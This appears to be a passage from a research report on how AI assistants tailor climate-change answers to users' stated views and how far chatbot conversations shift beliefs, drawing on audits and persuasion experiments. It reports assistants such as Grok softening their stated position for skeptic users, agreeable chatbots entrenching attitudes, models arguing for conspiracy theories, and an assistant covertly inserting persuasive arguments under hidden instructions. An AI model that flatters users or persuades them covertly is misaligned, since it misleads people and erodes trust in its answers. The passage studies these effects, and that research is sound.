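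Neither audit compared ChatGPT's memory with its custom instructions. An auditor could do so with three groups of accounts that use the same skeptical statement. Users in the first group would type it just before the question, users in the second would mention it in an earlier conversation that the app remembers, and users in the third would put it in their custom instructions. A fourth group without the statement would be the control. Comparing each group with the control would show how much the statement changes the answer when given in that way. The auditor should also check that the app saved the statement, because if it didn't, an unchanged answer would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't adjust to the user's stated views.

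New releases can make any of these results obsolete. NCSE's *What We're Up Against* reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok 3 whether climate change is an urgent threat and got a "both sides" answer, while earlier versions had echoed the scientific consensus. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* says the reply acknowledged findings from NASA and the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, then set them against the claims of people who play down the risks. By July 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 when users revealed nothing about themselves. The questions were worded differently, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but Grok's default answer seems to have moved away from the consensus and then back.

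How much a model mirrors its users can change between releases even when its average answer barely does. Timoneda had archived 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026 and compared them with Grok 4.3's answers. Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderate conservatives, while Grok 4.3's averaged 4.4 and 3.6. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.1 to 4.7. There is no such comparison for climate, and Grok 3 is no longer available for a new test. Auditors therefore need to test every user type at each release and save the conversations.

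### A table of positions for the forecast

A forecast needs the average position that each type of user receives. It depends on which assistants they use, and on whether they reveal a view or dispute the answer:

average position for user type s = Σ_a (share of their climate conversations on assistant a) × Σ_m (share in which they ask in manner m) × (position of assistant a for type s and manner m)

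The audits supply some of the positions, but the weights have to come from real conversations. Most users probably reveal little, since in Zu's analysis they stated an opinion in only 8% of WildChat's political conversations. Skeptics may state one more often, and stored memory can reveal a view the user does not repeat.

Suppose that 60% of skeptics ask without revealing a view, 30% reveal one, and 10% dispute the answer. Suppose also that a third of the disputed answers fall to 5 and the rest don't change. This second assumption is based only roughly on the UNESCO result, which measured accuracy, not position. Among accepting users, assume that 40% reveal their view and none dispute the answer. The table applies these invented weights to the audited positions for strongly skeptical and strongly accepting users.

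| Model | Skeptic reveals nothing | Skeptic reveals a view | Skeptic disputes the answer | Average for skeptics | Average for accepting users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

If only 8% of skeptics revealed a view and nobody disputed the answer, Grok's average for skeptics would be 9.4 instead of 8.4. Grok's answers therefore depend heavily on how people ask, while GPT-5.5's do so only to the extent that users argue back.

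People can also get different climate answers because they use different assistants, even if no assistant adapts to its users. Using the averages above, skeptics who have 10% of their climate conversations with Grok and the rest with GPT-5.5 receive an average position of 9.7. If Grok's share rises to 40%, the average falls to 9.3. A forecaster has to assume positions for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, for example by running the calculation once with GPT-5.5's positions and once with Grok's.

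To measure the effect of tailoring alone, the forecaster subtracts the position the same assistant gives users who reveal nothing. For skeptics in this example, the result is −0.2 points for GPT-5.5 and −1.2 for Grok. The scale rates the assistant's statements, and a reader's belief may move much less. It also combines cause and severity, so a forecast of Pew's figure should use a separate table that records only the cause of warming each answer gives.

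## How much one conversation changes climate beliefs

An audit shows what an assistant tells people, but not whether they believe it. To find that out, researchers run experiments. They randomly assign some participants to a conversation with a language model and others to a comparison task, and usually measure everyone's beliefs before and after. The effect per conversation is then

effect = average change after the conversation − average change in the comparison group

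The subtraction removes changes that have nothing to do with the conversation, such as those caused by careless answers in the first survey.

### One reservation and general belief

In the experiment closest to tailored wording, a model responded to each person's own objection. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, first asked participants to describe their main reservation about climate change. Of the 1,947 people who named one, 15% thought climate change has natural causes, 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about the economic consequences of climate policies, according to the paper's first version.

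The researchers then randomly assigned these people to three groups. One group talked to a model instructed to address their reservation. Another talked to it about an irrelevant topic. The third had the irrelevant conversation and then read a standard message about the scientific consensus.

The conversation about the reservation substantially reduced people's conviction in it, while the consensus message had no significant effect. General climate beliefs and attitudes changed much less. Both improved them slightly, but the conversation had a larger effect, particularly on donations to a climate charity and willingness to make sacrifices.

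One reason for the difference is that a general belief depends on many considerations. Suppose a rancher's view of climate change depends equally on five things, one of which is his conviction that natural cycles explain the warming. If a conversation lowers that conviction by 15 points out of 100 and doesn't change the other four, his general view changes by 3 points.

The way researchers measure a reservation may also exaggerate the change. The model argues against a particular statement, and the participant, who knows the purpose of the conversation, then rates the same statement again. Some participants will give the answer they think the researchers want. People in the control group, who chatted about an irrelevant topic, feel no such pressure, so subtracting their change does not remove this bias. The effect on donations is harder to explain by this bias.

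The choice between the two effects in a forecast depends on the survey question. Pew's question about causes measures almost the same thing as the reservation that warming is natural, so the larger effect applies to people with that reservation. Someone who feels overwhelmed probably already accepts the human cause, and could stop feeling overwhelmed without changing any answer to Pew. If the conversation persuaded one in ten of the "natural causes" group to name human activity, the share naming human activity among all people with reservations would rise by 1.5 points, however much their other reservations had shrunk.

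Results for committed skeptics are weaker. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (Hornsey et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which skeptics had short conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, with 949 people, participants became slightly less confident in their skeptical views and slightly more willing to act for the environment. Skepticism itself fell modestly only in the second, with 333 people, as did opposition to climate policies. Lower confidence alone may not change how people answer opinion polls.

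*Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,405 people who held negative beliefs about wind farms. After three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, participants agreed less with false claims about wind farms, were less confident in their opposition and supported wind policies more. However, the conversations did not always work better than static information on the same subject. The researchers checked the model's statements and found no clear case of it introducing misinformation.

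*The Effects of AI Conversations on Attitudes Towards Weather and Climate Science* (Davis, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 220 people, in which a chatbot reduced belief in a weather or climate conspiracy theory that the participant had chosen. Here too, the chatbot argued against one specific belief.

A conversation that is only loosely about climate may do nothing for general attitudes. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable consumption with a text chatbot or one of four speaking avatars, or to have no conversation. Only the avatar of a beluga whale, which described what was happening to its Arctic home, improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. The text chatbot, the version most like an ordinary assistant, did not. But each group had only about 96 people, so the experiment could easily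 have missed an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average.)

### Effects by party and initial view

A forecast needs a separate effect estimate for each group, because the people who ask assistants about climate don't represent the public as a whole. Czarnek and colleagues found that the conversation substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, though less than those of Democrats and independents. The first version of their paper also reported that people's initial beliefs did not affect the size of the effect. The current abstract omits that finding, and basing a forecast on it would be risky.

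In an experiment reported in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), participants talked for about five minutes with GPT-4o, which presented evidence against a false or unsupported political belief they held. They became less certain of all the beliefs typical of Democrats and most of those typical of Republicans. The exceptions were Republican beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

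The two studies can both be right. A Republican in the study by Czarnek and colleagues could name the cost of climate policy as the main reservation, and a model may ease a worry about cost more easily than it changes a belief about what causes warming. Goel's study may also have had too few people holding each belief to detect a small change. A forecaster estimating changes in beliefs about the cause of warming should still include a case with no effect on Republican skeptics.

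The oldest evidence on initial views comes from the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024, *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups*) had 3,290 online workers talk to GPT-3 for at least six rounds about either climate change or Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not instruct the model to persuade anyone, which makes the conversations more natural than in most later experiments. On climate, the quarter of participants who had initially accepted the science least moved 0.2 points further towards it than everyone else on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 5 points on a 100-point scale.

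The 0.2 is a difference between two groups that both talked to GPT-3, so it is not an effect per conversation. Without an untreated group, much of it could be a statistical artifact called regression to the mean. The lowest quarter on any survey includes some people who scored low by accident, and they tend to score higher the next time. In a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest quarter averages 1.7 standard deviations below everyone else. Suppose one standard deviation was 0.8 points, and 13% of the variation in scores was error, which fits the consistency that the researchers reported for their questions. The lowest quarter would then catch up by

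1.7 × 0.8 × 0.13 ≈ 0.18 points

even if nobody had changed their mind. The study is therefore weak evidence that skeptics are easier to move.

Better estimates for each segment would take large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment that compares only final scores needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups, or nearly 19,000 people across six segments. If researchers also measure beliefs beforehand, and the two measurements correlate at 0.8, they need only 36% as many, about 6,800. That is still several times the size of the experiments by Czarnek or Hornsey and their colleagues, and the Dismissive would be the hardest segment to recruit in sufficient numbers.

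### What people would have read anyway

A forecast depends on how much more a conversation changes someone's beliefs than what they would otherwise have read or done. Most experiments do not measure this, because their comparison groups do something that few people would do instead of asking about climate. Comparing with an irrelevant chat, for example, is close to comparing with doing nothing. Hornsey and colleagues had their comparison group read a press release about a climate science report, which is a tougher standard and may be one reason their effects were small.

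A comparison group can also make an effect look too big. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, an 811-person experiment on American support for Ukraine, one chatbot encouraged moderate positions and the control chatbot confirmed people's existing views. Polarization was about 20 percentage points lower with the moderating chatbot than with the control. If the control chatbot increased polarization, it accounts for part of that difference. Measuring how much would require a third group that didn't chat about Ukraine.

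The most useful comparison for climate comes from Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. They recruited 1,201 Americans from the Alarmed segment and divided them into four groups of about 300. One group asked questions of a GPT-4.1 model that had climate data and instructions to tailor its advice to each person's home, car and opinions. The second used GPT-4.1 without the data or instructions. The third searched the web and had to open at least five links, and the fourth did nothing. Everyone then ranked 14 actions, such as recycling, by how much they reduce a person's emissions. Participants did not know the test was coming, so they had less reason to please the researchers than people who rate the same statement twice.

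| Group | Average ranking error (places) | Intention to take high-impact actions (1–5) | Support for climate policies (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized climate model | 4.01 | 3.56 | 85.8 |
| Plain model | 4.23 | 3.43 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 85.6 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 | 85.3 |

People who used the personalized model placed each action an average of 0.25 places closer to its true rank than people who did nothing. Their advantage over people who searched the web was only 0.17 places and no longer statistically significant. The true advantage over search could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a third of a place, so the model may still teach more than a search does. The searchers did not clearly beat the people who did nothing, either. All four groups did badly. For comparison, someone who ranked the 14 actions at random would be off by 4.6 places on average.

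The plain model is more relevant to a forecast, since few people use an assistant that researchers have loaded with climate data. Its users scored almost the same as people who did nothing on all three measures. Remshard and colleagues conclude that the plain model increased intentions to take high-impact actions, but its users averaged only 0.03 points higher than the group that did nothing, a difference that chance could easily explain.

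Policy support is the measure closest to a general climate attitude. Users of the personalized model scored half a point higher on it than people who did nothing. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from about −1.7 to +2.8 points. The Alarmed already averaged 85 out of 100, so their scores had little room to rise.

A forecaster can adjust an effect for the alternatives with

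effect beyond the alternatives = effect of the answer − Σ (share who would have used each alternative) × (effect of that alternative)

In the ranking test, web search improved on doing nothing by 0.08 places. If half of the personalized model's users would otherwise have searched the web, the model's gain of 0.25 places falls to 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.21 places. This adjustment can also increase an effect. If an answer raises skeptics' agreement with the consensus by 2 points, and 30% of them would otherwise have read a website that lowers it by 3, the gain is 2 + 0.3 × 3, or 2.9 points.

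Remshard and colleagues removed the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results, to compare a model with ordinary websites. Most American adults read these summaries, so the difference between an assistant's answer and what they would otherwise have read may be smaller than any of these experiments suggest.

### When the model agrees with the user

In the experiments with skeptics and people with reservations, the model argued for the consensus position, usually because it was instructed to. An assistant that tailors its position to please a skeptic may argue against the consensus, so a forecaster can't assume it would have the same effect. Language models can also persuade people to believe false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly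 assigned them to a model that argued either for or against it. Participants whose model had argued for the theory later had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims.

An agreeable assistant follows the user's lead rather than trying to mislead them, so its effect depends on how people respond to agreement. The best-known experiments on this are three by Rathje and colleagues, none of which was about climate. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the first had 1,083 people discuss gun control with GPT-4o. The model was told to affirm their view, told to challenge it, or given no special instructions, and a control group chatted about dogs and cats. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

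In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, chatbots that affirmed people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that challenged those views had the opposite effect. People preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. A climate skeptic might therefore dismiss an accurate answer as biased and trust one that affirms their doubts.

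The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports the distinction between tailoring an answer's wording and tailoring its position. If the result carries over to climate, an assistant that acknowledges a rancher's frustration but gives him the same evidence as everyone else should do little to entrench his view. An assistant that lists only the evidence for natural cycles would do more harm, even in a neutral tone.

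Ordinary assistants may be less agreeable than the ones in these experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the standard models in Rathje's study had no effect on attitudes. In their own experiment, 1,510 Americans worked on 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either had no conversation or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot imitated ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

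Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the user's initial leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the distance between them. The more agreeable chatbot, which supported the user's leaning in 77% of its arguments, left that distance about the same as it was without any conversation. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected an agreeable chatbot to move people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think people pick up useful information from the answers and discount the flattery they have come to expect.

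The sign of the result depends on the comparison. The more agreeable chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not polarize them relative to no conversation. The comparison also matters in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), an experiment in *Science* on personal conflicts. One conversation with an agreeing model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship than a conversation with a model that avoided agreeing, so the result does not show what would have happened without AI.

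Only one of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks concerned climate. Participants stated how much money they would want in place of a carbon offset, and the wording apparently led those who valued the offset less to give higher figures. Most of the tasks were also new to the participants, who had no party line to defend. Climate falls between these decisions and Rathje's political topics, because the cause of warming is a factual question on which many people have taken sides.

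A simple model shows how a softened answer could still bring a skeptic closer to the consensus. Assume that an answer pulls people a small part of the way from their own belief towards the position it states:

change in belief = k × (position of the answer − person's belief)

In this example, a skeptic is at 20 and an accepting person is at 90 on a 100-point scale, and k is 0.05. Grok's average position in Timoneda's audit, converted to this scale, was 96 for users who had revealed nothing, 68 for strong skeptics and 84 for strongly accepting users.

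| | Skeptic | Accepting person | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 20.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Same answer for both (96) | 23.8 | 90.3 | 66.5 |
| Tailored answers (68 and 84) | 22.4 | 89.7 | 67.3 |

The tailored answers leave the two people's beliefs closer together than no conversation would, but 0.8 points further apart than a uniform answer would. The model may be too optimistic because it assumes that a skeptic who reads that warming is real but not very dangerous notices the first half. He may instead take the second half as confirmation, as the results on one-sided facts suggest, and move further away. An experiment could settle this by giving skeptics real answers from an audit, some tailored and some not, and measuring their beliefs afterwards.

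### Volunteers and people who choose to ask

Participants in these experiments are mostly paid volunteers, and the researchers choose the topic. Outside the experiments, people ask an assistant about climate for their own reasons, and skeptics often actively avoid climate science, as Bago, Muller and Bonnefon point out in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*. The skeptics who do ask may be unusually curious or may want material for an argument, and a forecaster can't learn which from experiments with paid skeptics.

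Skeptics may also be less likely to come back. In the GPT-3 study by Chen and colleagues, the quarter of participants who accepted climate science least were less satisfied with the conversation than the rest, by 0.42 points on a five-point scale, and less willing to continue it, by 0.61 points. If the people with the most room to change are also the first to leave, a paid experiment will overstate the effect on people who are free to stop.

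In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change or already knew ChatGPT found the claims and answers more credible. Such people are probably common among those who ask AI about climate change on their own. They may believe the answers but hardly change their views, because they already agreed.

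Suppose that one in ten participants in an experiment would have asked an AI about climate anyway. The conversation raises agreement with the scientific consensus by 2 points among them and by 6 points among the rest. The average effect in the experiment would be 5.6 points, nearly three times the effect on those who would have asked anyway, the group that matters for the forecast. Demographic weighting might not correct this, because people who choose to ask about climate may differ from others in the same demographic group.

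Researchers can test whether a conversation has a different effect on people who would choose it by asking people what they want before assigning them to a group. Conlon and Schwardmann did this for each decision, asking participants before random assignment whether they would rather talk to the chatbot about that task or a later one. They found no sign that people wanted advice most where it did least to bring them together, and those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. In a climate version, participants would choose from a list of topics they might ask an assistant about. Researchers would then assign the climate conversation at random, regardless of those choices, and compare its effect on people who picked climate with its effect on the others. If only 5% picked climate, a sample of 10,000 would include 500 such people, enough to detect an effect of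 about a quarter of a standard deviation among them.

### Starting values for each segment

Until such an experiment exists, forecasters have to use provisional values. For the Alarmed, half a point out of 100 is a reasonable start, based on the policy support that Remshard and colleagues measured. Zero is an alternative, because the plain model did no better than nothing. For the other segments, the experiments on reservations and skeptics found small effects on general belief. By a common convention, a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points if one standard deviation of climate belief is 25 points. That is probably too high for people who are free to stop reading.

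A range of 1 to 5 points would suit the Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged and Doubtful, and a range of 0 to 3 points would suit the Dismissive. These ranges are based on judgment rather than measurement, and they apply only when the assistant supports the consensus and the person would otherwise have read nothing about climate. If the assistant softens its position, the forecaster should lower the ranges and include a case in which the effect on skeptics is negative.

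## How effects change with the length and number of conversations

The starting values for each segment describe one conversation, but some people ask an assistant about climate change once a year and others every week. To account for this difference, a forecaster needs a dose-response curve, which gives the total effect for any amount of exposure.

### Four kinds of dose

"Dose" can mean the number of words a person reads, the number of turns in one conversation (a turn is a message and its reply), the number of separate conversations, or the distance between the assistant's answer and the person's own view. A rancher reads the same amount in one reply of 600 words as in six replies of 100 words, but only the six-reply exchange lets him object and get a response. If he asks again a month later, he may have forgotten most of what he read. If his belief is at 20 on a 100-point scale, an answer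 at 96 is 76 points away, while a softened answer of the same length at 68 is 48 points away.

Most experiments change two or more of these at once, so a result for one kind of dose does not automatically apply to another.

### Longer conversations

The only direct evidence on climate comes from Hornsey's experiments with skeptics. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports that extending the conversation from three rounds to six brought no additional benefit. But the effects were small, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain. If 300 people had each version, and their beliefs before and after correlated at 0.8, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations or more, which may be as large as the whole effect.

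Much larger experiments exist on politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 42,357 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, and some adults took part more than once. The model argued for one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

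Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it raised agreement by 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Even the remaining third may not be due to length, because the conversation also let the model respond to objections.

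The number of factual claims mattered more than the style of argument. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, so doubling that number would add about 1.7 points to the average effect of 9.4, an increase of less than a fifth.

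More claims also brought more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a longer climate answer contains a larger amount of accurate information.

A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), varied reply length directly. It limited some models to about 55 words per reply, while others averaged 294, over almost the same number of turns. The full effect was about 14 points, and the short replies were 4.2 points less persuasive. More than five times as many words therefore increased the effect by only about 40%. The researchers also slowed the short replies to human typing speed, about a minute and a half each, so part of the difference may come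 from the waiting.

In these experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The models with long replies made about 37 claims per conversation and those with short replies about 12. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the claims then adds

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

Going from 10 claims to 20 would add as much as going from 20 to 40.

Evidence on the number of turns is weaker because people usually decide when to stop. *Beyond One-Way Influence (2025)* tracked people's positions during long discussions with a language model and found that changes became rarer as the discussion went on. From turn 21, most people kept their position, but those still talking by then may have been unusually stubborn from the start.

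All these effects are much larger than the 1 to 5 points suggested earlier for most climate segments. The models were instructed to persuade, and many participants had probably never thought much about the policy they discussed. The shape of the curve is more likely to apply to climate than the size of the effects.

### Model, personalization and distance

The effect of each conversation may vary over a series of ten because the model may change between them. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point larger effect. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. An ordinary update to an assistant could therefore change the effect per conversation more than switching to a much bigger model would.

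Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. They gave some models the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In later experiments, they also trained models on personal details such as age, education and party, or used those details to choose the most promising reply.

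The 0.43-point estimate is the most precise measurement of what tailored wording adds to persuasion, since the model argued for the same position with or without personal information. It probably leaves out part of the benefit, because a model without that information could still adapt to whatever the person typed. The estimate therefore measures the value of knowing about someone in advance, and it does not apply when the model tailors the position it argues for.

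The evidence is mixed on whether answers further from a person's view move them more. The 2025 conversations fit this pattern, with opinions moving 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed and 9.4 points among all participants. But in an experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with stronger initial views. *The AI's Poker Face (2026)* reports that voice conversations changed opinions by different amounts depending on the model's stance, even when the model was not instructed to persuade. These findings don't give a reliable way to estimate how much less a softened climate answer would move a skeptic.

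### Repeated conversations

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to one, three or ten climate conversations. The nearest substitute is an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues with 3,160 participants. Of these, 1,422 used an assistant that followed hidden instructions to argue, in a sentence or two, against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary assistant, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

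After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In seven weekly surveys during those weeks, the estimated effect of the hidden arguments stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 and showed no sign of building up.

However, the assistant said little about basic income to the hidden-persuasion group. Four in ten people in that group never came across the subject. When it did come up, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Someone who asks about the climate gets a whole answer on the subject, so the result is a better guide to the effect of passing remarks about climate in conversations about other things than to the effect of direct answers.

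The researchers also looked for a larger effect among people who received more arguments. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings for an argument the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The effect was no larger in the first group, but the study may have missed a difference. If effects grew in proportion to the number of conversations, they might have been 0.05 standard deviations in the first group and 0.02 in the second, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

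Two other studies repeated conversations without varying their number. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians had four weekly conversations of ten turns each about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each one, they rated how far it had changed their opinion. Everyone in the final data completed all four weeks, and the study had no group without conversations, so we cannot tell from the data how the effect of four conversations differs from that of one. The 770 were also the most persistent of the 2,644 people who registered.

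In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)*, participants discussed particular news items with a model in three sessions, two weeks apart. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting ability to recognize it. Repeated climate conversations might work similarly, weakening each doubt discussed without making the person much more receptive to the next piece of climate science.

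### Why heavy users cannot supply the curve

Usage records seem to offer an easy alternative, since some people have many climate conversations and others have few. A researcher could plot belief against the number of conversations. But people who ask more differ already:

observed difference = effect of the extra conversations + difference that existed anyway

Suppose people who have ten conversations a year average 85 points of agreement with the consensus position, and people who have one average 70. If the two groups started at 84 and 69, each has gained one point. The nine extra conversations had no effect, although in a plot of agreement against number of conversations they would appear to add 15 points.

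Measuring the change in each person's opinion instead of the opinion itself removes initial differences between people, but not all of the bias. A drought may make a rancher worry about warming and also make him ask about it, so he would have changed his mind without the assistant. The bias can also make long conversations look less persuasive than they are, if people satisfied with the first answer stop asking while determined doubters keep arguing.

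Random assignment avoids this, even if people don't all receive the intended dose. In the experiment on basic income, assignment to the hidden arguments raised the share of people who received at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

for those who received an argument because of their assignment. This assumes that the instructions affected nobody else. A climate experiment could use the same method by sending some people one reminder to ask about the climate and others ten. All groups would answer the same surveys on the same dates, because answering repeated questions about climate may itself change opinions.

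### Three possible curves

In the formulas below, e is the effect of one conversation and n is the number of conversations. In a linear curve, each conversation adds the same amount:

total = e × n

In a curve that levels off, each conversation adds a fixed fraction r of what the one before it added:

total = e × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

In a threshold curve, nothing is added after the first conversation until the person reaches m conversations, when an extra change J occurs:

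total = e if n is below m, and e + J from m onwards

This could happen if someone gives up a general belief only after losing several of their reasons for it. The table uses an effect of 2 points for the first conversation and does not account for fading between conversations.

| Curve | After 1 conversation | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Levelling off slowly (r = 0.8) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
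| Levelling off quickly (r = 0.5) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Threshold (10 extra points at the fifth) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

An experiment with one conversation cannot distinguish between these curves, although their totals after ten conversations differ by a factor of five.

The evidence suggests that the effect of a single conversation does not increase linearly with its length. A short message achieved most of the effect of a conversation, and five times as many words produced far less than five times the effect. Hornsey's result fits a curve that levels off within three rounds, but it also fits a threshold beyond six rounds.

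The evidence on separate conversations does not rule out any of the three curves. The experiment on basic income makes a rapid build-up from brief remarks unlikely, but its results are compatible with a linear curve that rises very slowly, a curve that levels off, or a threshold that most participants never reached. The effect cannot stay linear indefinitely, because fifty conversations at 2 points each would move someone from one end of the scale to the other, but few people have that many in a year.

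A threshold would also be hard to see in averages. If some people change their opinions after three conversations and others after eight, the average rises gradually, much like the other curves.

The choice of curve also determines whether the estimate depends on how conversations are spread across people. In the earlier example of ten people with nine climate conversations between them, a linear curve gives an average gain of 1.8 points whether nine people have one conversation each or one person has all nine. The curve that levels off quickly gives 1.8 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Forecasters who use only the total number of conversations are therefore implicitly assuming a linear curve.

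Until a study randomizes the number of conversations, the curve that levels off quickly is a reasonable central case, because people who ask again will often read the same main facts. The linear curve can serve as the high case. At three conversations per asker, the curve that levels off gives 3.5 points and the linear curve gives 6. The choice of curve matters more for the heaviest users than for typical askers.

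### How tailoring changes the dose

Tailoring can affect how much climate information people receive as well as how persuasive it is. Bago and colleagues tested this by showing 2,000 Americans a simulated social media feed. Participants voted headlines up or down, bookmarked ten articles, and then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Some saw the original headlines, and others saw versions that a language model had rewritten to be less off-putting to skeptics. For example, "Inside the giant 'sky rivers' swelling with climate change" became "Chasing the storm: scientists fly into atmospheric rivers to improve forecasts".

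The rewritten headlines raised skeptics' upvotes for climate articles by 11 percentage points and their bookmarks by 7. The increase in bookmarks was not statistically significant among skeptics alone, but the effect on both measures was clearly larger for skeptics than for people who accept that humans cause climate change. After reading one article, participants moved 0.8 to 2.7 points towards the consensus on three measures of belief, with no sign that the rewritten headlines made this change larger. Every participant read an article, so there was no group of non-readers for comparison, and some of the change may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted.

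Tailored wording therefore seems to have made skeptics more willing to engage with climate science without making the science more convincing. Suppose an article moves skeptics who read it by 2 points, and better wording raises the share who read it from 40% to 47%. The average gain among all skeptics then rises from 0.80 to 0.94 points, or by 17%. That is more than three times the 5% that personalization added to the effect of a political conversation.

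The extra engagement may not last. There was some evidence that skeptics were more likely to regret bookmarking an article with a rewritten headline, and people who feel misled may avoid the next one. Rewording can also distort the message. A professional fact-checker rejected 19 of the 47 rewritten headlines that had passed an earlier test as not accurate or relevant enough.

Personalized assistants may change people's habits too. *Tailored to you (2026)* had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. Those with a personalized model differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. If people reveal more to an assistant that remembers them, the assistant has more information to use in tailoring its later answers.

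When people notice that an assistant is trying to persuade them, they can become less willing to keep using it, which would reduce their exposure to its arguments. In the experiment on basic income, people who were given the hidden arguments used the assistant about as much as the others, but were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to continue with it afterwards. An assistant that firmly corrects skeptics might lose some of them to a more agreeable one.

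This makes the effect of a tailored position harder to predict. In the earlier model, where each answer pulls a person 5% of the way towards its position, the skeptic at 20 gained 3.8 points from one uniform answer at 96. If softened answers at 68 lead him to have three conversations, he gains 6.8 points, although three uniform answers would have given him 10.8. But if he takes each softened answer as support for his doubts, the extra conversations increase the harm. To find out which happens, researchers would have to randomize how the assistant answers, let people decide how often to return, and measure both their beliefs and their number of conversations.

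## How long the effects last

Three climate conversations in a year add up to 3.5 or 6 points only if nothing fades between them. Researchers measure fading by questioning participants again weeks or months later. The retained share is the part of the initial effect that they still find:

retained share = effect at the follow-up / effect immediately after the conversation

Both effects are differences from a comparison group.

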